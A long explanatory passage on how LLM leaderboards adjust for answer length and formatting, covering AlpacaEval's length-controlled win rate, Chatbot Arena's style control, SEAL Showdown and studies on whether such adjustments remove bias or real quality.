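The improvement was uneven. Mixtral 8x7B's length-controlled score barely changed, staying between 23.0% and 23.7% under all three prompts. Claude 2.1's score still rose from 18.2% with the concise prompt to 30.3% with the detailed one, a swing of 12 points compared with 15 before. Claude 2.1 scored higher than Mixtral with its standard prompt but lower when asked to be concise.

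The other check was agreement with Chatbot Arena's voters. Across the 38 models on both leaderboards, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, which means the typical difference between a model's two ranks fell from about four places to about two. A bootstrap test, which repeats the calculation on random resamples of the data, gave a p-value of 0.07 for the improvement, which is weak evidence by the usual standard of 0.05. Dubois and colleagues also used this correlation to choose among several corrections, and choosing the best performer this way tends to exaggerate its advantage.

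LMSYS didn't introduce a style adjustment until August 2024, so the Chatbot Arena ranking used for the 0.98 correlation reflected any preference voters had for longer answers. AlpacaEval's documentation reports that the crowd workers who helped validate the original benchmark preferred the longer of two answers 64% of the time. If Chatbot Arena voters were similar, a metric with no length bias should disagree somewhat with their ranking, so a high correlation can't show that the bias is gone.

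Still, controlling for length raised the correlation. The simplest explanation is that the judge rewarded length more than voters did, though Maia Polo and colleagues later found that GPT-4 Turbo gave length less weight than voters did on Chatbot Arena conversations. Perhaps developers had tuned some models on the leaderboard to score well with the judge, and this added length that voters didn't much value. Or perhaps the improvement was partly luck.

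A later test gives some support to luck. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, compared both versions of AlpacaEval with Chatbot Arena's rankings from April 2025, on 23 mostly newer models. By then the style-adjusted ranking existed, so they could use it as the yardstick too:

| Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Raw AlpacaEval | Length-controlled AlpacaEval |
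|---|---|---|
| Ranking without style adjustment | 0.839 | 0.815 |
| Ranking with style adjustment | 0.761 | 0.746 |

Length control slightly lowered the agreement in both cases. With only 23 models, differences of about 0.02 are too small to show that length control does harm, but the gain from 2024 did not reappear. When Liu and colleagues averaged each model's rank on AlpacaEval with its rank on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions that a program can check, agreement with the style-adjusted ranking was higher with length control (0.925) than without it (0.891). But IFEval alone reached 0.919, so AlpacaEval added little.

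Some length-controlled scores look wrong. Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, scored 44.9%, ahead of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at 39.2%. But in the voters' ranking, adjusted for style, Llama was 22nd and Gemma 74th. Llama also had the higher raw win rate, so length control reversed their order.

All the correlations in the newer test are well below 0.98, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the stronger models in it. The leaderboard in March 2024 ran from about 2% to 50%, and models that far apart are easy to rank. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) also found that automatic rankings become much less accurate when models perform similarly. A gain of two or three points is a comparison between very similar models, so the 0.98 correlation is little reason to trust it. The verbosity prompts are better evidence for length control, which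 clearly reduced how much a model could raise its score by being verbose.

### Other corrections for length

People in the AlpacaEval community had proposed two simpler methods. The length-balanced win rate splits the instructions into those where the model's answer is longer than the baseline's and those where it is shorter, computes a win rate for each group and averages the two. (Judging answers only against opponents of similar length is a different approach.) The length-normalized win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average difference in length. Dubois and colleagues compared all of them:

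| Method | Sensitivity to verbosity prompts | Points gained by truncating bad answers | Correlation with Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 26% | 0.0 | 0.94 |
| Length-balanced | 15% | 40.8 | 0.95 |
| Length-normalized | 15% | 3.6 | 0.96 |
| Length-controlled | 10% | 8.5 | 0.98 |

(The paper's text rounds the sensitivity of the raw win rate to 25%.)

Length balancing is easy to understand, but it is unreliable when one group is small. Suppose a model writes more than the baseline on 795 instructions and less on 10. Those 10 answers determine half of its score, and a win rate computed from so few has a standard error of around 15 points. The truncation trick exploits the same weakness. The developer cuts the bad answers short, so nearly all the losses fall into the shorter group, and a few excellent answers can make up the longer group and count for half the score.

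Length normalization did surprisingly well and was harder to fool by truncation. Dubois and colleagues preferred the regression because it estimates a defined quantity and keeps the properties of a win rate. The regression also scored better on the other two checks. The differences between correlations of 0.95, 0.96 and 0.98 are small for 38 models, so they would be a poor reason on their own to choose one method over another.

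The choice of length adjustment can matter for a particular claim. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) checked 15 expected orderings of models with up to four judges, then repeated the AlpacaEval comparisons with two length adjustments. For one ordering, only one of the adjustments removed the judges' disagreement.

The regression could also control for other features, such as lists, by adding a term for each, but AlpacaEval's version controls only for length. According to its documentation, judges also favor answers that resemble their own, so an adjusted score can still overstate a model's quality. Zhao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on preferences from a reward model and raised its length-controlled win rate from 22.9% to 51.7%, which would put a model with 8 billion parameters slightly ahead of GPT-4 Turbo.

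### AlpacaEval in 2026

AlpacaEval's public leaderboard is no longer updated. The last official leaderboard file is dated 27 December 2024, according to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, so it leaves out every leading model released in 2026. Researchers who develop training methods still use the benchmark heavily, mostly on small open models. Ayyagari chose it in September 2026 as one of three benchmarks because it is common in published work on post-training. In November, *AERO* (2026), a paper on choosing which preferences to label, kept the length-controlled version as its primary external evaluation. *LSC-DPO* (2026) uses the length-controlled win rate as its primary metric instead of the raw win rate because preference training can lengthen answers.

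Adjusting for length can change whether a new method appears to work. In the table of methods for Llama 3 8B, the new method had a higher length-controlled win rate than DPO (49.0% against 48.2%) but a lower raw win rate (44.8% against 47.5%). Neither gap is large, and the length-controlled one is well within sampling error.

The name now covers several measurements. The papers on Llama 3 8B and on labeling preferences kept GPT-4 Turbo as both judge and baseline. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) kept the baseline but used GPT-4.1 as the judge, while Tsai and colleagues used GPT-4o as both the judge and one of the baselines. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) kept only the 805 instructions. It compared each trained model with its own untrained version, told the judge not to prefer an answer merely for being longer, and reported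 the raw win rate. *PLC-DPO* (2026) judged only the first 200 instructions to save money.

Scores from these set-ups are not comparable. Ordinary DPO on an 8-billion-parameter model has a length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo of 48.2% in the Llama 3 table and 16.4% in the paper with GPT-4.1 as judge. The training also differed, so the judge may not explain the whole gap. Tsai and colleagues point out that the 0.98 correlation with Chatbot Arena applies only to the original judge and baseline.

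The regression has spread to other tasks. *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) applies a version of it to translations and finds that the adjusted and raw win rates agree within one or two points, as one would expect when the source text largely determines the length of the translation.

The software Tsai and colleagues used reported a standard error of at most 0.26 points for their length-controlled win rates. They explain that this covers only the fit of the regression, not the chance involved in which 805 instructions were chosen. The raw win rate of their best Llama model had a standard error of 1.76 points, which is a more realistic guide. With 200 instructions, it would be about 3.5 points. A paper that reports a length-controlled gain of one point "plus or minus 0.2" probably shows nothing about how the model would do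 on other instructions.

The age of the judge may matter more than any of this. *LSC-DPO* evaluated an earlier project's models, trained from Llama 3 8B with various preference methods, on Arena-Hard with GPT-4.1 as the judge. All of them scored below the model before preference training, although the same methods had shown gains on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. The paper concludes that results under the newer judge may not be comparable with earlier reports, and it keeps AlpacaEval and MT-Bench as its main evaluations. This makes its results easier to compare with older work, but it also relies on the benchmarks where these methods look best.

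## Adjusting arena rankings for length and formatting

AlpacaEval corrects only for length, even though markdown influenced several of the judges Soumik tested more than length did. Arena's correction covers both, and it uses people's votes instead of a judge's verdicts, so it adjusts for what voters like.

In the summer of 2024, GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, shared a rank on Chatbot Arena with some of the largest models, while the Claude models ranked lower than many of their users expected. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (August 2024) attributed part of this to style. It introduced style control, a second version of the ranking that estimates how each model would score if answers did not differ in length or formatting.

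### Four new terms

The ordinary ranking predicts each vote from the difference between two models' strengths. Style control adds the differences between the two answers in length (counted in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write), headers, bold text and lists:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\left(\theta_A - \theta_B + \gamma_{\text{len}} z_{\text{len}} + \gamma_{\text{head}} z_{\text{head}} + \gamma_{\text{bold}} z_{\text{bold}} + \gamma_{\text{list}} z_{\text{list}}\right)$$

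Each *z* measures how much more of a feature answer A has than answer B does, and each γ measures how strongly votes are associated with that feature. The regression fits the model strengths and the four coefficients together. As with AlpacaEval, it can separate them because the relative lengths of two models' answers vary from prompt to prompt.

Suppose model A wins 56% of its votes against model B, a lead of about 42 points, and A's answers are always longer by an amount that would win 56% of the votes between two equally strong models. Style control then gives A and B the same score. If A had won 60% of the votes, style control would reduce its lead from 70 points to just under 30.

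AlpacaEval's regression fits a separate length coefficient for each model, whereas style control uses one set of coefficients for all of them. If a model's long answers win no more often than its short ones, AlpacaEval barely changes its score, but style control still lowers it at the average rate. If a model benefits from length more than most, style control corrects its score too little.

The two methods also measure length differently. Style control uses a relative difference:

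$$z = \text{normalize}\left(\frac{a - b}{a + b}\right)$$

where *a* and *b* are the two answers' token counts. LMSYS gives the example of two pairs of answers that each differ by 20 tokens. For 520 tokens against 500, the fraction is 20/1,020, or about 0.02. For 40 against 20, it is 20/60, or 0.33, which is 17 times as large. This seems right, since few readers would notice 20 extra tokens in a long answer, but in the short pair one answer is twice the length of the other. AlpacaEval's formula divides every difference by the same standard deviation, so it would treat the two pairs alike.

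The fraction can never exceed 1, however long an answer gets. An answer twice as long as its rival scores 0.33, and one ten times as long scores 0.82. For formatting, the formula as written already gives 1 when an answer has one bold phrase and its rival has none, the same value it gives for fifty against none. It is undefined when neither answer has any, so the code must handle that case separately. Style control therefore distinguishes formatted from plain answers better than it distinguishes lightly from heavily formatted ones, at least when the opponent writes plain text.

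### How much each feature is worth

LMSYS fitted the regression three times, with all four features, with markdown alone and with length alone:

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Converting these coefficients to percentages requires knowing their unit. LMSYS says it normalized the features to make the coefficients comparable, but doesn't give the formula. If it used the standard method, dividing each feature by its standard deviation, then an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival, from an equally strong model, wins about 56% of the votes. This is equivalent to a lead of about 43 points on the Arena scale. An answer with one standard deviation more lists, the strongest markdown feature, wins less than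 51%, and an answer one standard deviation higher on all three markdown features wins about 52%.

If the normalization only took the fraction, an answer twice as long as its rival would win only 52% of the time. The standard-deviation reading is more likely, but the 56% figure depends on it and needs that caveat when quoted.

The markdown coefficients shrink a lot when length is added to the regression. The list coefficient falls from 0.111 to 0.031, while the length coefficient barely changes when markdown is added. Answers with lists are usually longer, so a regression without a length term attributes some of the effect of length to lists. LMSYS concludes that length is the dominant style factor and that the markdown effects are second-order. Several of Soumik's judges differ from voters in this respect, so an adjustment that uses coefficients from Arena's votes would probably undercorrect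 for a judge's formatting preferences.

### The reversals of August 2024

Chatbot Arena gives models the same rank when their confidence intervals overlap enough, and five models shared 6th place in the unadjusted ranking. Style control spread them out to 4th, 6th, 9th, 11th and 18th. They are the second to sixth models here:

| Model | Unadjusted | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
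| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (August 2024) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024 preview) | 11 | 16 | 21 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 16 | 14 | 8 | 11 |

Claude 3 Opus ranked ten places below both GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini before the adjustment and above both after it. The three models that fell from 6th place are all smaller, cheaper versions of a larger model. A small model may learn a large model's presentation more easily than its knowledge, which would produce this pattern, though the votes don't show how any of these models acquired their style.

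ChatGPT-4o-latest stayed first throughout, but style may still have raised its original score, since a model with a big enough lead can lose points in the adjustment and keep its rank. Further down, where scores are closer together, a shift of a few points can move a model past several others. Score changes would therefore be a better measure of the effect of style than rank changes are.

The middle columns show the effect of each adjustment separately. Grok-2-mini dropped to 15th under either adjustment alone and to 18th under both, so it seems to have benefited from both length and formatting. GPT-4o-mini fell further when LMSYS adjusted for markdown than when it adjusted for length. Most of Claude 3 Opus's rise came from the markdown adjustment.

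This is odd if length is the dominant factor. One reason is that a model's shift depends on both the coefficient and how far its habits differ from its opponents', and Claude 3 Opus may have been unusual mainly in how little it formatted. The markdown-only regression probably also overcorrects, because its coefficients include some of the effect of length. It therefore adjusts a model that formats little as if it also wrote little. In the table, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo and the April preview of Gemini 1.5 Pro all move furthest under the markdown adjustment and come partway back when length is added. The last column, which adjusts for both, is therefore the most reliable.

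The same thing happened on hard prompts, a category that LMSYS ranks separately, so casual chat can't be the whole explanation. There GPT-4o-mini fell from 4th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 5th to 13th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th under each of the three adjustments. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 2nd to a tie for 1st. (LMSYS's summary also lists Llama 3.1 405B among the models that rose substantially. Its overall rank was 6th before and after, and on hard prompts it gained one place.)

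LMSYS is careful to call the analysis observational, since longer answers may also be better ones, for example when they spell out the reasoning.

### Tone and emoji

A program can count all four features, but it can't count friendliness. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, from April 2025, added the number of emojis and the tone of the answers. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash labeled the chatbot's tone in each conversation on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive, with instructions to ignore the user's messages and the mood of the subject itself. This table shows how often answers in the row's tone beat answers in the column's tone:

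| | Very negative | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very negative | – | 65% | 54% | 40% | 43% |
| Negative | 35% | – | 36% | 29% | 22% |
| Neutral | 46% | 64% | – | 41% | 36% |
| Positive | 60% | 71% | 59% | – | 45% |
| Very positive | 57% | 78% | 64% | 55% | – |

Enthusiastic answers beat those in every other tone. Neutral answers lost to every tone except mildly negative, and even very negative answers beat them. Arena suggests that the very negative answers won because some users ask the chatbot to roast them and vote for the model that plays along.

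These percentages overstate the effect of tone alone, because they don't adjust for length or for which models tend to write cheerfully. In the regression, tone has much smaller effects. The coefficient is 0.029 for a very positive tone and −0.026 for a neutral one, compared with 0.238 for length, which is close to its 2024 value. The two tones differ by about 0.05, whereas a win rate of 64% corresponds to 0.56. Because of the normalization, a complete change of tone may be worth more than 0.05, but it would have to be worth ten times as much to account for the 64%. Most of that advantage probably comes from longer answers and stronger models.

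LMArena also ran the regression without length and markdown. The difference between the coefficients for very positive and neutral tone grew from 0.05 to 0.09, so tone had captured some of the effect of the missing features, much as lists did for length. The emoji coefficient was very slightly below zero in both versions. Emojis may still have an effect, since they were in the text that the model labeled for tone, and the tone labels may have absorbed it.

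The labels also mix tone with substance. LMArena's example of a negative answer lectures the user about a redundant word in a riddle about how many sisters Sally has, then wrongly answers seven instead of one. Its example of a very negative answer bluntly but correctly tells the user that nobody ever moved Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge. Voters who marked down the first example could have been reacting to the wrong answer rather than the tone.

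Adding emojis and tone to the regression, alongside length and formatting, lowered the rankings of xAI's Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and raised that of Anthropic's more subdued Claude 3.7. LMArena said it would soon offer this control for every category of prompt. But the data it released that July lists only token and markdown counts as style-control inputs, so the ordinary style-controlled ranking may still not adjust for tone.

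### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

The experimental Maverick is an unusual test of how much style control can miss, because voters also judged another version of the same model. Meta released Llama 4 in early April 2025 and promoted Maverick's result on LMArena. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), Maverick ranked 2nd without style control and 5th with it. Meta acknowledged that the model on the site was an "experimental chat version", and several testers found that the Maverick available elsewhere performed quite differently.

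On 8 April LMArena said in a statement, which Willison reproduced, that Meta should have made the customization clearer. It also released more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head comparisons and promised to add the version that Meta had made public. The comparisons showed long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons.

The public version of Maverick entered at 32nd, The Decoder reported on 12 April. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* (2025) gives the same rank, behind GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been out for months. A Meta spokesperson explained that the experimental version was "a chat-optimised version we experimented with that also performs well on LM ...". Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained on test sets and blamed the uneven quality people were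 seeing on hosting services that had not yet set the models up properly.

The two versions were 30 places apart in the unadjusted ranking, and style control moved the experimental one down by 3. Measured in places, the adjustment removed a tenth of the gap.

This measure is rough because a place in the ranking can be worth many points or almost none, and The Decoder notes that the score differences were often marginal. The comparison also needs the public version's rank under style control, which neither article gives. Neither says outright that 32nd was the unadjusted rank, but it probably was, since readers had to turn style control on at the time. If the public version wrote shorter, plainer answers, it would have risen under the adjustment and narrowed the gap. But for style control to halve the gap, the public version would have had to rise 12 places, to about 20th, and no model in LMSYS's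 table for August 2024 rose by more than 6.

Some of the remaining gap is probably style that the four features don't capture. The experimental version dropped when LMArena also adjusted for tone and emojis, and nobody adjusts for flattery or chattiness. The limit on the relative difference may also have helped the experimental version, since very heavy formatting counts for little more than light formatting against a plain answer. But the two versions may also differ in substance. Tuning a model for conversation can make it better at working out what a person wants, and the public version may have suffered from the problems that Al-Dahle described.

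Luck in choosing which version to submit explains little of the experimental Maverick's high ranking. A lab can test many variants privately on the site and release the one with the best score, which inflates that score. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the effect at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it fades as new votes come in. The experimental Maverick continued to do well with new votes. It still ranks 9th, just ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash, in a worked example that LMArena published with its ranking code, using votes from 17 April to 25 July 2025 without style control.

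Voters evidently preferred the experimental version of Maverick, and continued to prefer it. Style control correctly lowered its rank, but anyone who took 5th place as the model's rank without the effect of style would have badly misjudged the version that people could download. A small drop under style control is therefore weak evidence that a model's rank reflects substance.

Arena now handles such cases with a rule instead of a regression. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a company that wants an early version of a model on the public leaderboard must confirm in writing that this version is identical to the one it will release. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can be re-evaluated.

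### Style control as the default

Style control has since become the usual way to read Arena's text ranking. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, which tracks the published data, labels the style-controlled version the default view. It listed Gemini 4 Carbon at 1,527.5 in late October 2026, and Arena's own page showed 1,527 on 22 November. The scores near the top of that page are almost certainly adjusted already, so a reader who discounts them for length would be correcting twice. Arena's staff also seem to treat the site's ranking and the style-controlled data as the same thing. When a user complained in andreferretti's *Text style control is out of sync* that a model in the site's top ten was missing from the style-controlled data, a staff member updated the data.

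Arena probably made style control the default between April and July 2025. In April, style control was still a switch on the page, and the log of method changes that Arena began in July has no entry for this change. The log implies that style control was the norm by 26 August, because it records an exception. Arena put the search leaderboard back on the ordinary Bradley-Terry model while it studied why style affects votes differently when models search the web.

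Arena also uses added terms to adjust for biases unrelated to how an answer looks. In May 2026, it added the term for an answer's position and another for models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation, because those models had an advantage in the votes.

The second version of LMArena's *Arena-Hard-Auto*, which is scored by a judge, has style control built in, and its documentation lists the style-controlled leaderboard ahead of the ordinary one. The style coefficients are based on a judge's verdicts instead of votes, so they describe that judge's preferences and would change with a different judge. A paper that reports an Arena-Hard score should state which of the two leaderboards the score comes from.

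### SEAL Showdown

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, built style control into its leaderboard from the start. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes an app where people chat with a model of their choice and are occasionally shown a second model's answer next to the first and asked which they prefer. Length had a large effect on the raw votes. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than the other answer won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. The remaining votes were presumably ties.

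Scale controls for the difference in tokens, the difference in the number of markdown elements and the difference in loading time. The published results include the effect of each control on the ranks:

| Model | Unadjusted | Loading time | Length | Markdown | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
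| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The adjustment for length caused most of the drop in scores for the two Gemini models, which wrote the longest answers on the site. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost first place to GPT-5 Chat and ended up 53 points behind it.

OpenAI's o3 kept the same rank under style control because the adjustments canceled each other out. Its interface often returned text without markdown, and adjusting for that alone would have raised it to 5th, but the other two controls pushed it down. A model's rank can therefore stay the same even when style affected its score, so the separate adjustments are worth checking.

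Scale counts loading time as a style feature because voters can see which answer arrives first. Voters preferred the slower answer, and Scale suspects they take a longer wait as a sign of more thought. A longer wait sometimes does reflect more thought, since models with extended thinking respond more slowly, and Scale found that thinking helped on harder prompts. Controlling for loading time may therefore remove some real quality.

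Scale's controls use plain differences, so 520 tokens against 500 counts the same as 40 against 20, and the correction keeps growing as answers get longer. Arena uses relative differences, so its correction levels off. This could be one reason Google's models fared so differently on the two leaderboards in 2025, though the leaderboards also have different voters. Cherry Studio's *Model Leaderboard* (2025) reproduces Arena's ranking for 25 June 2025, in which two Google models held 1st and 2nd place with and without style control. Without style control, four models within 6 points of each other shared 3rd place. Under style control, one of the two OpenAI models among them tied for 2nd and the other came 3rd, while the DeepSeek model came 6th and the xAI model 7th.

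### How far today's top models could move

LMArena (2025) found the style coefficients fairly stable over time. If length still adds about 43 points per standard deviation, answers about half a standard deviation longer would gain about 20 points, which was the gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 in November 2026. Without the adjustment, a length difference of that size could erase the lead or double it. Sampling error adds uncertainty, since Gemini 4 Carbon's late-October score was based on only 4,403 votes and had a 95% confidence interval of 1,518 to 1,537.

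Anyone can check a particular model using Arena's published dataset, which contains the full history of its text, vision, search and document leaderboards, both with and without style control. A model's lead over a named rival is a better basis for comparing the two versions than its own score, because only differences between scores are meaningful. If a new model leads its predecessor by 25 points without style control and by 5 with it, about 20 points of the gain are associated with length and formatting. If the lead is 25 points in both, the gain doesn't depend on the four measured features, though, as with Maverick, it may still depend on unmeasured aspects of style.

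## Deciding whether the adjustment removed bias or quality

Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th under style control. This shows that style had inflated its rank only if three premises hold, and the fall itself doesn't establish any of them. The style coefficients have to measure only a taste for presentation. The regression has to include the style features that matter, for the model's rivals as well as for the model. And the adjusted ranking has to reflect substance better than the unadjusted one.

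### Length as confounder and as mediator

Suppose someone asks two models whether a price that falls by 20% and then rises by 20% is back where it started. One answers yes, while the other writes out the steps (100, then 80, then 96) and answers no. Writing out the steps made the second answer both longer and correct.

If the question is whether voters like length, written-out steps are a confounder, a common cause that makes two things go together even if neither affects the other. The steps make an answer longer and can also make it more likely to be right. Even if voters choose the answer with steps only because it is right, the votes will still show long answers winning.

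If the question is which model is better, written-out reasoning steps are a mediator, a link in the chain from cause to effect. Writing out the steps leads the model to the right answer, which wins the vote. Holding a mediator fixed removes the part of the effect that runs through it. Because the steps make the response longer, holding length fixed removes some of the model's gain from reasoning.

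Both LMSYS and Scale AI call length a confounding factor. For a comparison between models that is, strictly, the wrong word. A confounder would have to influence which model appeared in the battle as well as who won. Arenas mostly pick the models at random, and the answer gets its length afterwards. Calling length a confounder therefore assumes that its whole contribution is unwanted, which is the point in dispute. (LMSYS does concede that the definition is "to some extent up to our interpretation".)

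*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) describes this problem in a different setting. Style training had cut a model's answers to roughly a tenth of their length and had also changed how often a detector found disclosures in them. Adjusting for length over-corrected, because the training had changed the length. The paper therefore had each version of the model aim for 100, 200, 400 or 800 characters and compared the versions by assigned length. Assigned length alone reproduced most of the gap. According to the paper, this shows that length is enough to produce most of the gap, but doesn't prove that the training produced it that way.

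### Two worlds with the same votes

Because style control gives every model its own score, the length coefficient comes from variation between battles: it depends on whether a model wins more often when its answer is unusually long relative to its opponent's. The regression then applies that coefficient to the average difference in style between the two models. In log-odds, roughly,

$$\text{adjusted lead} \approx \text{raw lead} - \gamma\,\bar z$$

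where γ is the style coefficient and *z* with a bar is the average style difference.

This would be safe if models varied their length at random. But a good model writes more where the question needs more, so its long answers often contain necessary work, and γ includes part of the value of that work. γ can also come out too small. If models ramble when they don't know the answer, their long answers win less often than the judge's preference for length would predict.

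A small example shows how little the votes can settle. Models A and B meet in 1,000 battles:

| | Battles | Won by A | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's answer is twice as long | 500 | 350 | 70% |
| The answers are equally long | 500 | 200 | 40% |
| All battles | 1,000 | 550 | 55% |

On the raw votes, A leads by about 35 points on the Arena scale. Style control estimates that A would win 40% of the time at equal length, which puts it about 70 points behind and moves it from first to second.

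One possible explanation for these votes is that A pads half its answers at random, and voters like the padding even though it adds nothing. On substance, voters prefer B's answer 60% of the time on every kind of question, so style control is correct to rank B above A.

In another scenario, voters don't care about length. Half the questions require several steps of working, and on those A writes out the steps and gives the better answer 70% of the time. The other half are simple, both models answer briefly, and B gives the better answer 60% of the time. A therefore gives the better answer in 55% of all battles, so the raw ranking is right, and style control has penalized A for writing longer answers to questions that needed them.

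The votes, lengths, coefficient and fall in rank would be the same whether voters like padding or A's long answers are actually better. A million more votes would narrow the confidence intervals but still fit both explanations and any mixture of them. Telling them apart requires checking the quality of A's long answers or changing the length of its answers experimentally. Padding A's answers in the equal-length battles would raise its win rate there from 40% to 70% if voters like padding, and leave it at 40% if they respond only to quality.

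### What people choose when the content is the same

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) came closest to that intervention in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They had GPT-4o rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, then asked people which version they preferred. For length, they used 100 short questions from Chatbot Arena and took the majority vote of three paid annotators on each pair.

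They rewrote each answer twice, a method from Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*. A language model told to lengthen an answer and change nothing else will usually fix typos and tidy the prose as well. If the tester compares the rewrite with the original, those repairs count as an effect of length. The method instead compares the longer rewrite with a shortened rewrite of it, so that both versions have had the repairs:

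$$\text{effect of length} = \mathbb{E}\left[R(\text{lengthened}) - R(\text{lengthened, then shortened})\right]$$

where *R* is the score from a reward model. Reber and colleagues tested this by adding typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel. A simple comparison of scores made it look as if the reward model disliked opening vowels, and so did a single rewrite. The double rewrite correctly found almost no effect. On real reward models, the simple comparison gave much larger effects of length than the double rewrite did, and Reber and colleagues suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons.

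Bharadwaj and colleagues report that people chose the longer versions 33.7% of the time, while the reward models chose them 60.1% of the time. Only about 89 pairs had a clear majority, so the human figure could be off by ten points, but it is still well below half. But when the change added structure, such as turning prose into a list, the models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, and people preferred it about as strongly.

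If this carries over to arenas, it reverses the usual reading of the coefficients. Length has the largest coefficient in LMSYS's regression, but people don't seem to want extra words for their own sake, so the coefficient would mostly reflect what the extra words contain. Formatting has small coefficients, yet people do seem to like it when the content is held fixed.

Several things limit how well the result generalizes. The annotators had to justify their choices in writing, which probably made them read more closely than someone voting on a website. The questions were single sentences, where padding is easy to notice. The double rewrite works only if the rewriter makes the same kinds of accidental change in both directions. That is doubtful for length, because lengthening tends to add facts and shortening tends to drop them. In the paper's own example, the longer answer about exercise adds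 advice to do 30 minutes a day. For structure, the appendix prints the wrong instruction for the second rewrite (to remove agreeable language), presumably a copying error.

Judges may also respond to content more than to word count. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2025) conclude from controlled experiments that length influences judges through the amount of information in an answer. A judge that rewards information isn't obviously biased.

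More information can still mislead people. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that longer explanations made participants more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), adding an explanation made people adopt the model's answer more often whether it was correct or not. Because an explanation is content, a test that adds padding would miss this effect, as would simply dividing answers into style and substance. In medicine, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the answers people preferred were longer but tended to do worse on the criteria that matter for safety.

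### The French votes

The most thorough attempt to decide between bias and quality using votes alone draws on data from Compar:IA, an arena that the French government opened to the public in October 2024. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analyzed 137,293 French-language votes that had a clear winner, covering 116 models with at least 100 battles each. They measured only the text on the screen when the person voted, because about 11% of the conversations continued afterwards.

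They fitted the same kind of regression as Arena, with more features. Besides formatting and length, they measured readability, sentence length and vocabulary variety, which is the share of distinct words within a moving window of 50 words. The table gives the change in the odds of winning for an answer one standard deviation higher on each feature:

| Feature | Alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
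|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | – | – | +16.8% |

The last column covers only 127,092 votes because some answers lacked a language measurement. On those votes, the figure for bold fell from +20.4% to +11.0% when length and language were added to the regression. For two equally strong models, that is a drop in win rate from 54.6% to 52.6%. Nearly half of the apparent preference for bold was therefore shared with length and language, and nobody knows how much further the figure would fall if the regression also included an unmeasured property such as correctness.

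Vocabulary variety has the largest positive coefficient in the full regression, but Arena's style control doesn't include it, which casts doubt on the assumption that the measured features cover the relevant style. A model that formats heavily can fall below a rival that appeals through wording or tone only because the regression adjusts for formatting and not for those features. LMArena added tone and emoji to its analysis for this reason. But adding features doesn't always improve the adjustment. Varied vocabulary may come from using the right technical terms, in which case controlling for it removes substance.

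The ranking depends heavily on which features are controlled for. Controlling for the full set moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places and Mistral Large fell 33, while GPT-5.3 rose 43. Controlling for formatting alone moved models less, though Mistral Large still fell from 3rd to 24th.

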